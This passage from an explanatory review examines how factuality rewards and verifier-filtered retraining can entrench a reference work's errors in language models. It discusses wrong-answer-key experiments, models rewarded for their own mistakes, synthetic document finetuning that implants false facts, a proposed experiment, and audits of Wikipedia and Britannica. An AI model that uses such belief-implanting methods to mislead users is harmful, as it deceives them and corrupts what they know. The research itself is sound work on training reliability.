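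Applying Rad and colleagues' equation to a fixed wrong entry is an inference from their work, because they did not study such entries. On the bridge question, suppose the model only ever answers 1931 or 1913. The verifier accepts 1931, the true answer, 0% of the time and 1913, the false one, 100% of the time, so J is −1. The equation then predicts that the model will move toward 1913 as reliably as it would have moved toward 1931 with a perfect verifier.

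Now suppose that 3% of the entries in a training set are wrong in this way and the rest are right. The average J is

0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × (−1) = 0.94

This verifier has a J of 1 on 97 questions out of 100, where the model learns the truth, and a J of −1 on the other 3, where it learns the error. Its average J would be excellent if the mistakes were random, and a developer judging by that average would expect training to run slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. But "rate, not fate" does not apply to those 3 questions. Extra training helps against random noise, but here it makes the model's answers worse.

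According to the equation, wrong answers take about 2.6 times as long to reach 95% when they start at 1% as when they start at 25%. With only eight rollouts, the rise from 1% would take even longer, because the equation describes average behaviour in very large groups, and most groups of eight would contain no 1913.

Questions with more than two possible answers fall in between. If half of the model's wrong answers are 1913 and half are other years, the verifier accepts half of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones, so J starts at −0.5. It moves toward −1 as training removes the other years. If the model never outputs 1913, the verifier accepts nothing and J is 0. J is therefore negative when a wrong label is active and zero when it is inactive.

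Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show in experiments that an average error rate can also mislead in other ways. They trained small models on sums with a verifier that also accepted answers near the correct total. When they halved the accepted range, so that it lay entirely above or below the total, the verifier made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to overestimate or underestimate.

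In other runs, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", one model learned to write imitation computer code with invented results, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. A wrong encyclopedia entry should do less damage overall, because 1913 earns a reward only on the question about the bridge, while the chosen word earned one on every question. Gupta and Joshi make a similar distinction. In the studies they reviewed, errors that a model could learn to trigger at will led to plateaus or collapse, while errors tied to particular questions gradually reduced accuracy or stayed contained. They also note that there is not yet a counterpart to the theory of random errors for errors that depend on the model's response.

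A developer may therefore see nothing alarming in the overall score while the model learns to give a few hundred false answers almost every time. Correcting the answer key later may not undo this. Once the model gives 1931 in only one rollout out of a thousand, fewer than 1% of groups of eight contain it. The corrected label then has almost no effect, because the verifier has hardly any true answers to reward. Rad and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, GRPO cannot recover an answer whose probability has reached zero.

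### Can correct entries rescue wrong ones?

Because all questions share one model, training on one can change the answers to another, which the analysis so far has left out. Yang, Zhu and colleagues saw this when they trained a model on mathematics problems, half of which had wrong reference answers. Early in training, the model's most common answer became more accurate on both halves, even though the verifier rewarded wrong answers on one. Later, progress on the mislabeled problems fell behind.

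Their explanation is that correct items teach methods that also work on mislabelled ones. A model that gets better at algebra on a thousand correct problems becomes more likely to solve the thousand-and-first, whatever its label says. Their theorem states when this help is strong enough. It follows the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of the true answer and that of the false one on a mislabelled item, which changes on average in proportion to

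drift = γ · (1 − ρ) · G_c − ρ · G_n

ρ is the share of wrong labels. G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly labelled and mislabelled items. The important quantity is γ, the coupling, which measures how much an update toward the true answer on a correct item also favours the true answer on a mislabelled one. The first term is help from the correct items, and the second is the pull of the wrong labels. The drift is positive, and the true answer gains, when ρ is below a threshold:

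ρ_c = γ · G_c / (γ · G_c + G_n)

Above the threshold, false answers come to dominate. The theorem also requires that the model start out more likely to give the true answer and that each question have enough rollouts. It covers only the early phase of training, which fits the observation that the mislabelled problems later fell behind.

If the two kinds of advantages are equally large, the threshold depends only on the coupling:

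| Coupling γ | Largest share of wrong labels that correct items can outweigh |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% |
| 0.03 | 2.9% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

With 3% wrong entries, the coupling must be slightly above 0.03. That seems easy to achieve in mathematics, because problems share methods. But learning the correct birth dates of a thousand painters gives a model no method for working out another painter's, so the coupling between isolated facts is probably close to zero. The threshold for wrong entries shrinks with the coupling, so even a very small share of them can exceed it.

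There are two reasons to think the coupling is not exactly zero. First, facts are sometimes connected. François de Bourbon-Montpensier was born in 1492, so he is unlikely to have received a dukedom that year. A model that can detect such implausible dates might resist the false one in Wikipedia's table. Second, training on facts may teach a general habit, such as giving the answer most strongly encoded in the model. If that habit earns rewards on 97 questions out of 100, it could also support 1931 on the bridge question.

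Neither reason helps if the model already prefers the false answer, as it may when pretraining included many copies of that answer. The theorem's starting condition then fails, and a stronger tendency to rely on memory would favour the error. Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained only on mathematics and did not measure the coupling between isolated facts. Their result is a good reason to expect some resistance to wrong labels in reasoning tasks, but little reason to expect it for dates, names and places. Their method for replacing suspect labels with the model's own most common answer builds on the early improvement and depends on the same coupling.

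### Repeated training with the same verifier

A loop begins when one model's output becomes training material for the next. Developers often filter this material and keep only what a verifier accepts. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked what happens after many rounds of this filtering and retraining.

Yi and colleagues analyse linear regression, a standard way to estimate how one quantity depends on others. The researcher starts with an estimate based on real data, uses it to generate artificial data, removes the points the verifier rejects and makes a new estimate from the rest. The verifier relies on its own assumption about the correct relationship, which the paper calls its "knowledge center", and accepts points that lie close enough to what this assumption predicts.

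Filtering removes outliers, which makes the estimate less erratic, but it also favours points that agree with the verifier, which introduces the verifier's bias. In a single round, the gain from removing outliers can easily outweigh the bias, but over many rounds the bias dominates. Yi and colleagues prove that there are retraining procedures in which each round shrinks the expected distance between the estimate and the verifier's belief by a constant factor, apart from random error. If the amount of accepted data keeps growing, that random error disappears and the estimate converges to the verifier's belief. A stricter verifier makes the estimate converge faster, but to the same value.

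Invented numbers make the consequences easier to see. Suppose the true value is 10, the first estimate is 8, and each round closes 30% of the remaining gap to the verifier's belief:

- With an unbiased verifier, which believes 10, the estimate approaches 10 and the error disappears.
- With a mildly biased verifier, which believes 11, the estimate reaches 9.97 after three rounds, but it then overshoots to 10.65 after six and finally approaches 11. The error falls from 2 to 0.03 and climbs back to 1.
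- With a strongly biased verifier, which believes 13, the estimate ends 3 away from the truth, further than where it began.

Mildly biased verifiers are probably the most common kind in practice. With such a verifier, accuracy gets worse after the third round. But a developer who sees only the verifier's judgments has no reason to stop there, because agreement with the verifier keeps improving.

In a simulation by Yi and colleagues, the estimates settled at a biased verifier's belief over 60 rounds, as the theorem predicts. They also trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output, each time keeping the 10% of images of each digit that a verifier rated most realistic. With the strongest verifier, which was trained on 60,000 real images, the generator improved substantially at first and then plateaued, while with weak verifiers it plateaued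 early or got worse. In a third experiment, a small language model improved at summarising news for several rounds before levelling off. The verifier scored summaries by their overlap with reference summaries, so the experiment could not show what happens when the references are wrong.

Without a verifier, repeated training on model output can lead to model collapse, a progressive loss of quality and variety. Yi and colleagues cite Shumailov and colleagues (2024) for evidence that repeated training on unfiltered output distorts the range of what a model produces. They cite Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) among those who found that accumulating data over the rounds keeps the error within limits. In the regression model, each unfiltered round adds new random error to the previous estimate, so the estimate wanders with nothing pulling it toward a particular value. A verifier stops the wandering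 by pulling the estimate toward one value, which may be wrong.

When a model is retrained on text that agrees with an encyclopedia, the encyclopedia's content, including 1913, naturally corresponds to the verifier's belief. This is an analogy, because the theorem concerns numerical estimates and a verifier that filters data, whereas here the model learns separate facts and the verifier scores rollouts. The analogy also suggests that the three cases can occur together, since the encyclopedia is an unbiased verifier for most facts and a strongly biased one for the few it has wrong.

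The theorem also assumes that the verifier's belief stays fixed. If editors add model-written text to the encyclopedia, the verifier's belief and the model's estimate move toward each other. In the example where the model's first estimate is 8 and the verifier's belief is 11, they would meet somewhere between those numbers. Only new evidence from outside would pull the meeting point toward the true value of 10.

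### Why a copy adds no evidence

Editors and readers usually compare sources rather than rely on a single verifier, and agreement between sources makes a claim more credible. How much more credible depends on how independent the sources are, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence.

If a newspaper report is four times as likely to appear when a claim is true as when it is false, the report's likelihood ratio is 4. A reader who starts with even odds on the claim has odds of 4 to 1 after seeing the report, or a probability of 80%. A second, independent report with the same ratio multiplies the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or about 94%.

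If the second report is a copy of the first, then given that the first exists, the copy would have appeared whether the claim was true or false. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many copies there are. A reader who mistook one report and nine copies for ten independent reports would arrive at odds of more than a million to one.

Copies can also outweigh good evidence if they are counted as independent sources. Suppose the encyclopedia and four websites that copied it give 1913, and one old newspaper gives 1931. If the encyclopedia and the newspaper are each right 80% of the time and these are the only possible years, the evidence is evenly balanced. Counting every page as independent gives odds of 256 to 1 in favour of 1913.

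Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice should choose between experts who disagree. One of his suggestions, as Lahno recounts in *Challenging the Majority Rule*, is to check whether additional experts agree. But Goldman also argued that the number of experts who agree can mislead on its own, because a follower who would repeat a leader's opinion whether or not it was true adds no evidence beyond the leader's own word.

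*When experts disagree* (2006) accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but rejects Goldman's general principle that opinions should be discounted when they are not independent. It argues that his formal case depends on an illegitimate assumption and that his examples are not convincing. The failure of the principle also matters for how much trust rumours deserve.

A dependent report can still provide some evidence. If a magazine editor checks claims taken from the encyclopedia and prints 90% of the true ones and 60% of the false ones, a printed claim has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. This raises the odds that the claim is true from 4 with the original report alone to 6 with both, a probability of about 86%. The increase is larger than a copy would provide but much smaller than an independent report would.

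Both positions are compatible with Bayes' rule, under which a second source supports a claim only if it is more likely to repeat the claim when it is true than when it is false. An editor who checks dates against newspaper archives meets this condition, but one who checks them against the encyclopedia, or asks a model trained to agree with it, does not. The travel page's owner checked nothing, so the page was almost as likely to repeat the date if it was false as if it was true. Citing the page in a footnote makes the false date look supported without adding evidence. Applying the rule requires knowing who copied from whom, which is often difficult to find out.

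### A toy model of errors and corrections

Such a footnote matters mainly because it can delay a correction. A toy model shows how much delay alone could change the accuracy of a reference work. Suppose that each year a share n of the true entries becomes false and editors correct a share c of the false ones. If E is the share of entries that are false, then

yearly change in E = n · (1 − E) − c · E

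The share stops changing when new errors and corrections balance:

E = n / (n + c)

The rates in this example are invented. Suppose 0.2% of correct entries become false each year. If editors correct 10% of the errors each year, the long-run share of false entries is 0.2/10.2, or about 2.0%. If they correct only 4%, the share rises to 0.2/4.2, or about 4.8%. The number of new errors per year hardly changes, but the average error survives for 25 years instead of 10.

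Several of the processes described so far could lower c. Readers are less likely to question a date that has a citation, and those who do may consult a model that has learned the same error. If AI-written text brought in more errors, n would also rise. Doubling n to 0.4% with c at 4% gives a long-run share of 9.1%.

After the correction rate drops from 10% to 4%, the share of false entries rises from 2.0% to only about 2.5% in five years and 2.9% in ten. An audit of a few hundred entries during that decade could easily miss the increase.

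The model treats all entries alike, although editors probably correct a famous person's birth date much sooner than the date of a small-town bridge. This difference matters even if the average correction rate is known. Suppose editors correct errors at 18% a year in the popular half of the entries and 2% in the obscure half. The average rate is still 10%, but in the long run 1.1% of the popular entries and 9.1% of the obscure ones are false. Overall, 5.1% of the entries are false, instead of the 2.0% that the average rate implies.

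## What happens when models are trained on false answers

Theory predicts that a model will learn an error in its answer key if it already sometimes gives the false answer. Two experimental studies of wrong answer keys, published in spring 2026, seem to reach conflicting conclusions.

### Two experiments with wrong answer keys

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Yuxuan Zhu and Daniel Kang used GRPO to train the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys with different shares of wrong answers. The wrong answers were the model's own earlier mistakes, so many were probably active labels, meaning false answers that the model still sometimes gave.

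Zhu and Kang found that the more wrong answers the training answer key contained, the less accurate the model was on new problems, and they found no safe level of error. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower than with a correct key when 10% of the answers were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. Training on an entirely wrong key improved the model no more than rewarding it for putting its final answer in a box, whatever the answer was.

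Training on an answer key of random numbers left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. Most random numbers are inactive labels, which in theory only waste rollouts. But this key had no correct entries, so almost all the rewards came from chance matches, and the model probably learned from those.

Better training methods did not make up for wrong answers. Zhu and Kang tried five refinements of GRPO with an answer key that was half wrong. One of them corrects the reward for a known error rate, and they gave it the true rate. None of the five beat standard GRPO by more than 2 points on every test, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below standard GRPO trained with a clean key. The reward correction assumes that errors are random, but these errors depended on the question.

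Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of training on human errors. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in plain English with database queries, and corrected errors in 372 of them. They then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on each version. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate than those trained on the corrected ones.

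Rahman, Shen and colleagues found less harm from false answers in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026). They trained several Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, usually with 2,048 questions. To corrupt an entry in the answer key, they sampled 96 answers from the model and replaced the correct answer with its most common wrong one. With up to 30% of the key wrong, accuracy in most settings stayed close to what it was with a correct key. On mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on the graph puzzles, got worse once half of the key was wrong.

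| | Zhu and Kang | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the wrong answers | The model's own mistakes | The model's most common mistake in 96 attempts |
| Check that they were wrong | Answer-checking program, GPT-5 models and samples read by hand | Answer-checking program |
| Models | One Qwen model for mathematics, five larger models for database queries | Qwen and Llama, 1.5 to 8 billion parameters |
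| Tasks | Mathematics, database queries | Mathematics, science, graph puzzles |
| Result | Losses at every noise level | Little loss at 30% in most settings |

### Why the results differ

Some of the answers labelled wrong in such experiments are correct. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported that training on wholly incorrect answers came within 5 points of training on clean data on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Zhu and Kang started from that dataset, read 20 of the supposedly incorrect answers and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form.

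Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem and used GPT-5 to compare the labels with these lists. They removed 16.4% of the labels, leaving 12,769 problems. They argue that the hidden correct answers had made earlier training look more robust than it was.

Rahman and colleagues describe no check of this kind. They treated an answer as wrong if their program rejected it, but a rejected answer that the model gives often may well be the correct one in an unusual form. If 16.4% of their wrong labels were also correct, a stated error rate of 30% would really be about 25%, and 70% would be about 59%. These figures are only illustrative, because the two studies used different questions. But even at 59%, most of the labels would be wrong, so unchecked labels cannot explain all of Qwen's tolerance.

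The studies also judge success differently. Zhu and Kang count any loss relative to clean training as damage, while Rahman and colleagues emphasise how much of the improvement survives. When half the training answers were wrong, Zhu and Kang's models scored a little over 3 points below clean training on MATH-500. Rahman and colleagues saw a small Qwen model gain about 30 points on the same test after training on only eight questions. A 3-point loss can look like robustness when compared with a gain of that size.

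The choice of model probably matters most. Reinforcement learning seems to improve Qwen's mathematics partly by bringing out abilities it already has, and even a poor reward can do that. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers still dispute the reason, but some suspect that Qwen's training data included the test. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen could complete 54.6% of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could complete only 3.8%.

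To test the importance of prior knowledge, Rahman and colleagues trained a small Llama model on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked solutions with explicit reasoning. The model then improved even when 70% of the answers in the key were wrong. Training on the worked solutions alone was not enough. The selection of questions may also have helped, because they kept only those that the model answered correctly at least once and wrongly at least once in 16 attempts, so it could already produce the correct answer to every question.

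Other claims of robustness concern random mistakes. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarise, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a general-purpose Qwen model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% after clean training. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when they reversed 30%, although the verifier's J was still positive and Rad and colleagues' equation therefore predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi think that distinguishing random reversals from wrong labels that follow the model's own errors resolves most of the conflict in this literature.

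An encyclopedia's errors are fixed and often active, so Zhu and Kang's experiments are the better guide to them. A model has also probably learned much less about an obscure bridge than Qwen had about school algebra, so Qwen's tolerance of a 70% error rate is a poor reason to expect models to tolerate factual errors.

### Accuracy is not the same as adopting an error

Both studies mostly tested reasoning, and both measured accuracy on new problems. Neither reports how often a trained model gave the false answers in its answer key. A model could improve at algebra while memorizing a few hundred wrong answers, and its test score would reflect only the improvement.

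Rewards during training indirectly show whether a model is learning false answers, since high rewards on a mostly wrong answer key mean that it is giving them. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's rewards on mathematics were nearly the same at every level of corruption, which suggests that it learned the false answers about as easily as the true ones. Llama also often gave correct answers that its written reasoning did not support, which Rahman and colleagues take as a sign that it was memorising answers.

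Zhu and Kang's model earned 149% more reward on average from the wrong answer key than from the clean one. Part of this gap probably existed from the start, because the wrong answers were ones the model already tended to give. But its range of answers also narrowed. When the tests allowed several attempts at each problem, its score was up to 6.1 points lower than before training. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which the model earns rewards for its existing mistakes and stops exploring alternatives. In the bridge example, the model would stop producing the rollouts that still give 1931 as the answer.

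### Teaching a model a false fact

Researchers use synthetic document finetuning to test whether a model adopts a particular falsehood. They have a language model write thousands of documents that treat the false claim as true, then continue training another model on them. This training uses no verifier or reward.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this method to teach Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time. For each fact, they produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including imitation news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One of the false facts was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

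Slocum and colleagues say that a model believes a claim to the extent that it treats the claim like knowledge from its original training. They measured this in three ways:

- **Use.** They gave the model tasks that depended on the fact without mentioning it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Resistance.** They told the model that its recent training had included something false, asked it to find the error in a text, or had another model argue against the claim for four turns.
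- **Internal representation.** They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers, to separate true statements from false ones, and checked how the probes classified the new claim.

The trained models adopted most of the falsehoods, applied them in related tasks and usually defended them in debate. Telling a model to answer from first principles had only a small effect. When Slocum and colleagues stated a falsehood in the model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the model also used it but often abandoned it when challenged.

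How well a falsehood survived depended heavily on its plausibility. In their hardest test of how a model represents false facts internally, Slocum and colleagues taught a smaller Llama model 20 false and 20 true facts, then searched for any probe that could pick out the false ones.

| Kind of falsehood | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Took hold, and the probes detected none |
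| Recent events covered by the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 | Took hold, and the probes missed three of five |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly took hold, but the probes detected them |
| Obvious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often gave way under scrutiny, and the probes detected them |

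The results for the latest events need some caution, because the model often favoured the false version even before this training. A trained model's behaviour can also be inconsistent. In the gravity example, the model used the false law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to the false option in a multiple-choice question before training. This accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in outcome between facts on most measures. Active labels similarly depend on how the model behaved before training. A wrong year for a small-town bridge is plausible and contradicts little of what the model has learned, so it is among the easiest falsehoods to teach.

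### How much text it takes

The false facts typically took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 million to 5 million tokens. One mistaken sentence in an encyclopedia provides far less exposure, even if a few dozen other websites copy it. But reinforcement learning can reward the same false answer many times. Slocum and colleagues found that, with the amount of training held constant, repeating a small set of documents worked about as well as using a large, varied set, as long as the falsehood was plausible. Repeating a question in reinforcement learning might have a similar effect.

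Varied training documents helped the false fact spread into related tasks. Training on paraphrases of one description was enough to change the model's answers to direct questions, but the fact spread much less. A reward attached to one question might therefore teach a model to say that the bridge opened in 1913 without changing its answer about whether cars could cross there in 1920. This is an inference from studies that trained models on documents, and none of them tested it with a reward.

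The apparent authority of the documents made little difference. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and models learned the falsehoods equally well from each version. Replacing technical language with everyday words weakened the effect somewhat, but it also made the documents more generic, so it is unclear which change was responsible. A travel page and a newspaper archive might therefore influence a model about equally, although an editor would trust the archive far more.

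Warnings in the text may not protect a model either. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents that contained a false story and repeated warnings that it was false. In one story, the singer Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The trained models answered a broad range of questions as if he had won. In the large model Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, training raised the average rate of belief in the false claims from 2.5% to 88.6%. Yet models recognised the same claims as false when the documents were included in a question instead of the training data. Keeping a "citation needed" tag when converting an encyclopedia to training text may therefore do little good, though a single tag in a varied corpus differs greatly from a set of documents about one story.

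Longer reasoning and larger models did not solve the problem in these experiments. Slocum and colleagues taught six false facts to Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons before answering, and found that up to 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning hardly changed its answers. It switched between the false and true versions in at most 10% of its reasoning. Across models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, the falsehoods were at least as entrenched in the larger models as in the smaller ones.

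*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief*, a partial replication of earlier work on the method, questions what these tests measure. It argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than a single belief that a test could look up. *What happens when you train models on false facts* found that teaching false facts to a 3-billion-parameter model also changed its beliefs about unrelated control statements. An 8-billion-parameter model's beliefs about the controls were more stable, but the false facts did not always spread to related beliefs.

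### The missing experiment

Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, lists no experiment that uses a factuality reward based on a reference with planted errors. The studies that train with rewards on wrong answer keys do not track each false answer, and the studies that do track a false answer, by implanting it as a fact, use no reward. An experiment combining these methods could show how readily a factuality reward entrenches an error.

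Researchers would first collect facts whose true answers they can confirm from sources independent of the reference, such as official registers or newspaper archives, and choose a plausible false answer for each. Before training the model on the false answers, they would ask it each question about 100 times to measure how often it gives the true answer, the chosen false answer, some other answer or a refusal. The test set should include false answers that the model gives often, occasionally and never.

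Next, the researchers would make two altered copies of the reference. Suppose training uses 20,000 facts, including 1,200 test facts. A random half of the test facts would be wrong only in copy A and the other half only in copy B, so each copy would have 600 errors, or 3% of the training facts. The researchers would train identical models on the two copies and repeat each run several times. Each test fact would serve as its own control, because training would reward one model for the false answer and the other for the true one.

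This many facts is enough to detect modest effects. If a model gave the false answer to 10% of the 600 questions with planted errors, and its counterpart gave it to 5%, the gap would be more than three standard errors, before allowing for differences between runs. Comparing groups of facts with different starting probabilities would need more questions.

The researchers should alter every passage that states a test fact, because if they miss one, the verifier could use it to reward the true answer. They should also keep the verifier off the live web, where it could find the true answer. In a separate set, they could leave one correct passage in place to see how the verifier handles a contradiction.

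A further run would use a clean reference but reverse 3% of the verdicts at random. Its J would be 0.94, the same as the average for the reference with planted errors, so any difference in results would come from the planted errors being consistent rather than random. Another run could train a model directly on the false answers, to show whether having to produce an answer before earning a reward offers any protection. The researchers should also repeat the experiment with different rewards, because a penalty for contradictions may only teach the model to omit the date.

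After training, the researchers would test four things:

- **Recall.** How often does the model give the false answer, the true one, another answer or a refusal, including when the question uses new wording? Counting refusals separately would distinguish a model that has learned 1913 from one that has merely stopped saying 1931.
- **Confidence.** What probability does the model give to each answer, and how sure does it say it is? A confident error does more harm than a hesitant one.
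- **Spread.** Does the error affect related questions, such as whether cars could cross the bridge in 1920? Unrelated facts of similar obscurity would show whether training has disturbed the model's knowledge more generally.
- **Resistance to contrary evidence.** Does the model change its answer when it reads the newspaper report that gives 1931? Its counterpart, trained on the true date, should read an equally convincing report that gives 1913. If both refuse to change, the reward has made the model stubborn in general. If only the model with the error refuses, the falsehood has become unusually hard to correct.

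*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) averages three tests of a false fact into one score. A single score is convenient, but it would hide a case like the gravity model, which used a false law and also identified it as false. The researchers should report the three results separately.

Finally, the researchers would correct the reference and continue training. If the true answers returned quickly, a developer could repair most of the damage by updating the snapshot. If they did not, it would probably be because the model had almost stopped producing them. The researchers could test this by counting the true answers just before the correction.

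## How accurate reference works are

A factuality reward can only entrench errors in the reference, so the number of those errors matters. Researchers have estimated it by asking experts to mark a sample of articles and by searching a whole reference for contradictory statements. An expert can recognise a false date that appears only once, but checking is slow, so these studies cover a few dozen articles. A search for contradictions can cover millions of articles, but a contradiction alone doesn't show which statement is false.

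### Nature's test of Wikipedia and Britannica

The best-known expert test of reference works' accuracy is *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head* (Giles, 2005), published in the journal Nature. It reported that Wikipedia's science entries came close in accuracy to those on Encyclopædia Britannica's website. The Signpost, a newspaper about Wikipedia written by its editors, called it one of the first formal reviews in which experts compared Wikipedia with another publication (*Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica*, 2005).

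Nature's news staff chose subjects from a wide range of sciences and asked independent scholars to review 50 pairs of articles from the Wikipedia and Britannica websites, without telling them which was which. The reviewers looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and 42 of them returned usable reports. The staff counted the problems, leaving out some omissions and clumsy phrases that they thought would not matter to a typical reader. They counted 162 in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per article. Only eight of the 285 problems were serious, four in each encyclopedia.

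El Louadi writes that Giles's article judged this gap "statistically negligible". Giles called the difference "not particularly great", which is an opinion about its size, not the result of a statistical test. If the problems had occurred independently, a gap of 39 would be about 2.3 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. But problems cluster in particular articles, and Wikipedia's entry on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev had an unusually large number, so the real uncertainty is larger than that calculation suggests.

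The counts may also depend on the reviewer. *Nature’s Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis* found a correlation of 0.574 between the two encyclopedias' counts for each subject, so when a reviewer found many problems in one article, they usually found many in the other. Some subjects may be harder to write about, or some reviewers may be stricter. The data can't separate these explanations because only one person reviewed each pair.

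### Which of Britannica's objections hold

In March 2006, Encyclopædia Britannica called Nature's study "completely without merit" and demanded a retraction (*Fatally Flawed*, 2006). Nature (2006) refused the next day.

One complaint was that some of the texts did not come from the encyclopedia. The articles on Dolly the sheep and the scientist Stephen Wolfram came from Britannica's yearbooks, and the one on ethanol came from its encyclopedia for students. Nature answered that it had compared websites, and that its staff found these texts by searching Britannica's site for the subjects. That is a fair reply about the website, but it means the count does not measure the accuracy of the main encyclopedia.

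Britannica also objected to the use of excerpts. Its article on lipids ran to 6,000 words, but the reviewer received only the 350-word introduction and complained that it did not mention saturated and unsaturated fats. Nature said that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias to make the lengths comparable. Britannica is right about omissions, because a reviewer can't tell from the introduction what the full article omits. The objection is weaker for factual errors, since a sentence that is false in an excerpt is usually false in the full article too.

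For the aldol reaction, a reaction in organic chemistry, Nature's staff had combined passages from two Britannica articles. After Britannica took out newspaper advertisements, Nature accepted in a longer reply that the combined text might have confused the reviewer. It added that two of the four problems the reviewer found were factual errors unrelated to the combining of passages.

The most serious complaint was that Nature had not checked its reviewers' claims. One reviewer marked Britannica wrong for spelling an Italian town's name "Crotone" instead of "Crotona", although Crotone is the modern name. Another disputed the publication date of a book by the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, for which Britannica had followed the Library of Congress. Nature admitted that it had not checked such claims, but argued that the reviewers did not know which encyclopedia they were reading,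 so their mistakes should have affected both about equally.

Blinding protects the comparison from reviewers' prejudice, but mistaken complaints about both encyclopedias would still inflate both error counts. Blinding also didn't cover the choice of excerpts, since the staff who prepared them knew where they came from. The study is therefore better evidence that the two encyclopedias were roughly similar in accuracy than that either had three or four errors per article.

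The dispute gives a rough lower limit on the number of problems in Britannica. Nature noted that Britannica had contested fewer than half of the 123 problems. If Britannica was right about all of those, at least 62 remained, or about 1.5 per article. Comparing that figure with Wikipedia's 162 would be unfair, because Britannica had no reason to look for mistaken complaints about Wikipedia. Some of Britannica's defences were also weak. A reviewer had objected that its article called Mendeleev the 17th child in his family when he was the 13th to survive. Britannica replied that scholars disagree about whether he was 13th or 14th, but either number would still make "17th" wrong.

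Nature's totals also combine false statements with omissions, which limits their use to a developer choosing a reference. A factuality reward can teach a model the reference's false statements, while omissions affect the score differently. The totals count problems per article, not the share of statements that are false.

### An AI-assisted check of Wikipedia's best articles

Wikipedia has changed a lot since 2005, and language models have made checking it much faster. In October 2025, Tilman Bayer, a Wikipedia editor since 2003, began asking ChatGPT each day to find at least one error in the article featured on the site's main page. He used the "Extended Thinking" version of GPT-5, which reasons before answering, and checked the reported errors himself. *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (Bayer, 2025) reports that 28 of the 31 articles contained at least one error that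 he confirmed.

Only about 0.1% of Wikipedia's articles have reached featured status, which requires a review for accuracy, among other things. Yet some of the errors in these articles were old. In the article on 70 Pine Street, a New York skyscraper, the fact box listed 70 floors, although the introduction gave 67. An apparent vandal had changed the number in the fact box in 2020. The article on the actress Angela Lansbury said that she had "assumed ownership" of the television series *Murder, She Wrote*, which belongs to Universal. An anonymous editor had added those words in 2008.

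The model was often wrong too. Bayer confirmed 38 of its 56 allegations, or 68%. In one case, it wrongly said that a source cited for the sales of the video game *Terraria* did not contain the figure. Another allegation shows a limit of Wikipedia's rules. The article on the actor Chris Pratt said that *People* magazine had ranked him second on its 2014 list of the sexiest men alive. Bayer thought the model was probably right that the magazine had published no such ranking, but the article faithfully repeated a report from a generally reliable news site, so he left the case undecided.

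The result sounds worse than it is because it counts every article with at least one error. If each article contained 200 separate facts and errors fell among them at random, an error rate of about 1.2% would be enough for 90% of articles to contain one or more. The true rate could be higher or lower, since the model usually stopped after reporting one or two possible errors and Bayer did not count the facts. He alone judged the errors, and he considered a few of the confirmed ones a bit nitpicky. Still, the check shows that a plain factual mistake can remain for years in even Wikipedia's most carefully reviewed articles.

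### Searching all of Wikipedia for contradictions

Semnani and colleagues at Stanford used CLAIRE, a program built around a language model, to search Wikipedia for anything that contradicted a given atomic fact. The program could search repeatedly, look up unfamiliar terms and check whether two passages were about different people with the same name. It then scored how likely a contradiction was, from 0 to 1.

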